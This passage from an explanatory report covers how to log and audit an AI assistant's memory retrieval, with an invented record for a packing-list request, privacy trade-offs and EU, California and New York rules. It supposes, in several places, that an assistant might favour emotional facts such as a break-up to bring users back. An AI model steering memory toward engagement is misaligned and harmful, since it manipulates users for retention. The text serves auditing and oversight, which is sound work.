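| Field | What to record | Question nobody can answer without it |
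|---|---|---|
| Store version | The exact contents of the store at that moment, and any topics the user had ruled out | Did retrieval pass over the hand luggage, or was it missing from the store? |
| Candidates | Every fact the system considered, including the rejected ones | Did the break-up displace something more useful? |
| Scores | The total for each candidate and each component | Did emotion decide the ranking? |
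| Propensities | Each candidate's chance of entering the context | Do mentions bring users back, or do they go to users who would have returned anyway? |
| Context | The facts the model read, word for word and in order | Did the model ignore a fact or never receive it? |
| Instructions and model | The version of each, and the settings for randomness | Did a new release change what the assistant brings up? |
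| Mentions | The facts the reply mentioned, and the method of detecting them | How often does the assistant bring up the break-up when it has it? |
| Experiment group | The product tests that included this user | Which of several simultaneous changes raised the number of mentions? |
| Outcomes | Return visits, ratings, cancellations and deleted memories | Does the assistant favour facts that bring users back? |

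The store version matters even if the user never opens the assistant again, because some scores depend on time. In the earlier invented retrieval example, the break-up scored 29.2 and ranked above the hand luggage. Thirty days later, its score would have fallen to 24.4 while the luggage stayed at 27.2. An auditor who repeated the search then would find the luggage ranked first and could wrongly conclude that it always had been. OpenAI offers a version history of saved memories on some plans, but it doesn't show which version a particular reply used.

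The log has to include a long list of candidates. In Behnam and Wang's test of the memory system Mem0, the needed facts that the search missed had a median rank of 139 among 291 stored facts. A log of the top 50 candidates would have left out more than half of these missed facts. Identifiers and scores for all 291 would take only a few kilobytes. For a much larger store, the system could log the top-ranked facts and a random sample of the rest, along with the sampling rate.

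The log should also show whether each fact entered the context through the ranking or the lottery. In Behnam and Wang's design, the lottery can draw a fact that the ranking has already selected. That fact was certain to be in the context, so an analyst who used its lottery probability would give it the wrong weight.

The log has no field for silent influence because the system can't observe it directly. To test for it later, an auditor needs the exact context, instructions and model. The company can store each version of the instructions once and refer to it by number.

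Some evidence about motive applies to a whole release rather than one reply. For each release, the company should keep a file with the reward definition, the A/B test results and the reason for choosing the winner. Each record can then refer to that file.

### A complete record for one packing list

This invented system selects the three facts with the highest scores. It is also running the withholding experiment described earlier, with health facts exempt.

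| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time and user | 2 November 2026, 09:14; user 7F31 |
| Request | "Packing list for a three-day work trip" |
| Store version | 212, with four facts and no topics ruled out |
| Retrieval rule | Version 8, three highest scores |
| Instructions and model | Instructions 31, model 14, randomness setting 0.7 |
| Experiment group | Withholds each selected fact with a probability of 20%, except health facts |
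| Context, in order | "Recently went through a break-up"; "travels with hand luggage only"; "has a knee injury" |
| Reply | Stored in full as reply 88102 |
| Facts mentioned | Hand luggage and break-up, found by detector version 3 |
| Outcomes after 30 days | First return after two days; no rating, cancellation or deleted memory |
| Release file | 19 |

The record also needs a line for each candidate. The first three columns of numbers add up to the score, apart from rounding.

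| Candidate | Match to request | Strength without emotion | Added by emotion | Score | Propensity | In context | Mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-up | 19.0 | 6.8 | 3.4 | 29.2 | 80% | Yes | Yes |
| Hand luggage | 25.0 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 27.2 | 80% | Yes | Yes |
| Knee injury | 20.0 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 22.4 | 100% | Yes | No |
| Dog called Milo | 15.0 | 5.5 | 1.7 | 22.2 | 0% | No | No |

Without the emotional term, the break-up would still have ranked in the top three and entered the context. The facts might have appeared in a different order, though, and an auditor could test whether order affects the reply by regenerating it with the order reversed. To prevent the mention, the company would have to raise the retrieval threshold or change how the model uses retrieved facts.

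The knee injury and Milo both fail positivity. The experiment never withholds the knee injury, and Milo missed the top three by about 0.2 points and so had no chance of being included. The auditor therefore can't estimate how either fact affects return visits, however many records like this one the company collects. The auditor can estimate the effect of the break-up by combining enough of these records.

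### When the memory is a summary

The record above is designed for facts that are stored and scored separately. A summary like ChatGPT's might combine several facts in one sentence, such as "Recently separated, and walks the dog, Milo, most evenings despite a bad knee." In that case, no software scored the break-up's relevance to the luggage question.

The system can record a link from each sentence in the summary to the messages behind it. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (Loomba and Leong, 2026) describes a hypothetical mistake that such links would expose. A user with a gluten allergy asks for a bakery for a friend who loves sponge cake, and the assistant concludes that the user is no longer allergic. If the model supplies the links itself, they may be wrong, like any other explanation it gives of its output. An auditor can check a link by removing the message, having the model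 regenerate the summary several times, and seeing whether the sentence disappears.

Successive versions of the summary show when each fact was added, expanded or dropped. Suppose that over three rewrites the break-up went from five words to thirty, while the hand luggage was dropped. If the user hadn't mentioned the break-up again in that time, it would be worth checking whether the summarizing step favors emotional facts. The log should therefore also list the chats the model read for each rewrite, because the facts the model left out of the summary are equivalent to rejected candidates.

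To find out how a sentence affects a reply, the auditor reruns the request without that sentence. Our example sentence contains three facts, so removing it would test all three at once. To test only the break-up, the auditor has to rewrite the sentence to leave out that fact. The new wording can itself change the reply, so the auditor should include a control version that rewords the sentence but keeps every fact.

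At the earlier figure of roughly 430 replies per comparison group, using replays to test a 20-sentence summary one sentence at a time would take 8,600 replies, plus 430 with the summary intact. Removing whole paragraphs first would narrow the search. The company also has to keep the old model usable, or run the replays on a sample of conversations before retiring it.

A summary can have propensities too. The company could have the model write ten drafts from the same chats, save them all and use one at random. If nine drafts include the break-up, the propensity for including it is exactly 90%. The experiment would only use summaries that the model could have written anyway. But drafts that omit the break-up will differ in other ways, so the auditor would have to average over many users to separate the effect of the break-up from the effects of those other differences.

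### Protecting the log

A full log copies the most personal things users have told the assistant, and the copy may remain after the original is deleted. If the traveller deletes the break-up from the memory page, record 88102 still contains it. Loomba and Leong point out that saved memories are usually kept in identifiable, searchable storage, much like a conventional database of personal information, and carry duties of access, correction, deletion and security. A retrieval log linked to a user would probably carry the same duties.

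OpenAI says it may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days, for safety and debugging. It doesn't say whether those logs record which replies used the memory. Thirty days would be long enough to see whether someone returned within a week, but too short to study attachment over several months. An auditor who came every 90 days would find logs for only the last 30 days.

Deleting everything at the user's request can also bias the results, since people may delete a memory because a mention of it upset them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant mentions the break-up to 1,000 users and 100 of them delete it. The following week, 30 of those 100 return, as do 540 of the other 900, so the true return rate is 57%. If the company erases all records of the people who deleted the memory, the rate in the log will be 60%. If 58% of comparable users who saw no mention return, a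 loss of one percentage point would look like a gain of two. The company could avoid this by adding each deleted case to a running total for its type of fact, with nothing that identifies the person.

Pseudonymous identifiers help with deletion. The log holds codes for the user and the facts, while the text of each fact is stored elsewhere, encrypted with its own key. If the user deletes the fact about their break-up, the company destroys that key and keeps the scores. The log still isn't anonymous, because the company can link the codes to the user. They therefore remain personal data under the GDPR, and a rare combination of facts and visit times could identify someone even without that link. An auditor also can't tell from a code whether the assistant needed the fact to write a packing list.

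Short retention is a problem for the same reason, unless reviewers label the facts early. They could mark each fact as needed or not needed before the 30 days are up, and the company would then delete the text and keep the labels.

Logging only a sample of users puts fewer people at risk. If the company logs 1% of users, it needs about 1.05 million exposures of each type of fact across the whole product to collect the 10,500 required by the earlier calculation. It should sample users rather than single conversations, because an auditor has to follow the same person from one visit to the next. A 1% sample is enough to estimate averages, but it will almost certainly not include the reply a particular user complains about, and it may contain too few members of a small group of susceptible users to study them.

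With secure access, reviewers work on the company's premises or systems, and the company restricts what they copy or take away. This keeps the detail that an audit needs and limits what auditors can leak, but a breach or a curious employee at the company could still expose the log. A reasonable compromise would be to keep full records for a random 1% of users who have agreed to it, label them under secure access within 30 days, and then keep only codes, labels, scores and outcomes.

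### What the rules require

The record-keeping rule in the European Union's AI Act doesn't cover an ordinary assistant. *Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that others can identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples of high-risk areas. Writing packing lists falls in none of these areas, but a recruitment tool built on the same model could be covered.

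Even for high-risk systems, the logging duty begins only on 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the timetable in July, cites delays in preparing technical standards among its reasons. As the appliedAI Institute notes, the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record. Article 12 lists fields, such as the start and end of each use and the database searched, only for certain biometric systems.

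Two technical standards are meant to supply more detail. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the international one, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft and that the European one, prEN 18229-1, was out for comment. The international draft offers a common structure for event logs, to be used alongside a risk management system, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*. VDE, a German engineering association, explains that the European draft also relies on risk management to identify which events to log. A company that doesn't regard memory retrieval as a risk might therefore follow both standards without logging any rejected facts.

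Laws on companion chatbots are more relevant. Twelve US states had passed them by September 2026, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in effect, and the other nine take effect in 2027. Their common themes are telling users they are talking to an AI, protecting minors, responding to crises and not posing as a licensed professional.

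California has since gone further with SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, which the governor signed on 10 September. The text on CalMatters (2026) requires companion chatbots to switch off "persistent conversational memory" for children by default from July 2027, and lets only a parent switch it on. The definition of that memory excludes information needed for a child's safety or to enable user preferences, so a 15-year-old's chatbot might still remember a preference for hand luggage, but not a break-up. The law also requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from telling children they need to return frequently, or from claiming to understand them through a special relationship.

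Operators that allow children must have an independent audit by 2029 and every two years after that. Auditors get "all documentation reasonably necessary", which the operator must keep while the chatbot is in use and for five years afterward. The law doesn't specify a log of retrieved facts, so an auditor may receive policies and test results but have no way to reconstruct a single reply. According to the California Assembly's analysis, an earlier draft included an "ephemeral mode" that would have permanently deleted interaction logs within 48 hours, but the final definitions leave it out.

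The final law requires an operator to keep the relevant records for at least three years if it has warned a parent about an imminent risk of self-harm, or knows that a child died or seriously harmed themselves because of the conversations. This requirement takes priority over deletion. A transcript alone would not show which stored facts the model had read.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) bars chatbots from using information about a minor's health or personal matters if the user shared it more than twelve hours earlier or in any previous session. The law covers generative AI that holds an ongoing conversation, with some exceptions, so it can apply to general assistants. Operators must also apply the ban to everyone whose age they haven't checked. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that the governor signed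 the law on 28 October 2026 and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Under this rule, a chatbot writing a teenager's packing list could not use last week's break-up or knee injury, although the injury might be useful. In *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, Brinsa (2026) repeats a more serious example from the Future of Privacy Forum. If a child mentions a peanut allergy one day and asks about a candy bar with peanuts the next, the law may prevent the chatbot from using the allergy to warn them. Brinsa also notes that the law doesn't define a session.

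The New York law doesn't require logging, but without a log a company would struggle to show that it complied. Because the ban covers any use of a fact, a list of the facts the assistant mentioned isn't enough. The company would need to show what was in the context, when the user had shared it, and what the company knew about the user's age at the time. Penalties of up to $25,000 per violation give companies a reason to record this information, though some may prefer not to create evidence against themselves.

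China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, published draft rules for human-like AI services in December 2025. The draft would have barred providers from making users' dependence a design goal. An auditor there would need to check what has since become law.

### Who can see the logs now

The companies hold most of whatever retrieval logs exist today. Users see only a partial list of sources, and the histories that Dash and colleagues collected didn't show which candidates the system had rejected or how it had scored them. The Digital Services Act may give approved researchers some access, within the limits described earlier.

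California's auditors will be the first outsiders with a regular right to see a companion chatbot operator's internal documents. The state's Attorney General will receive a summary of each audit and can request the full report for cause. The public will get only a high-level summary on the operator's website.
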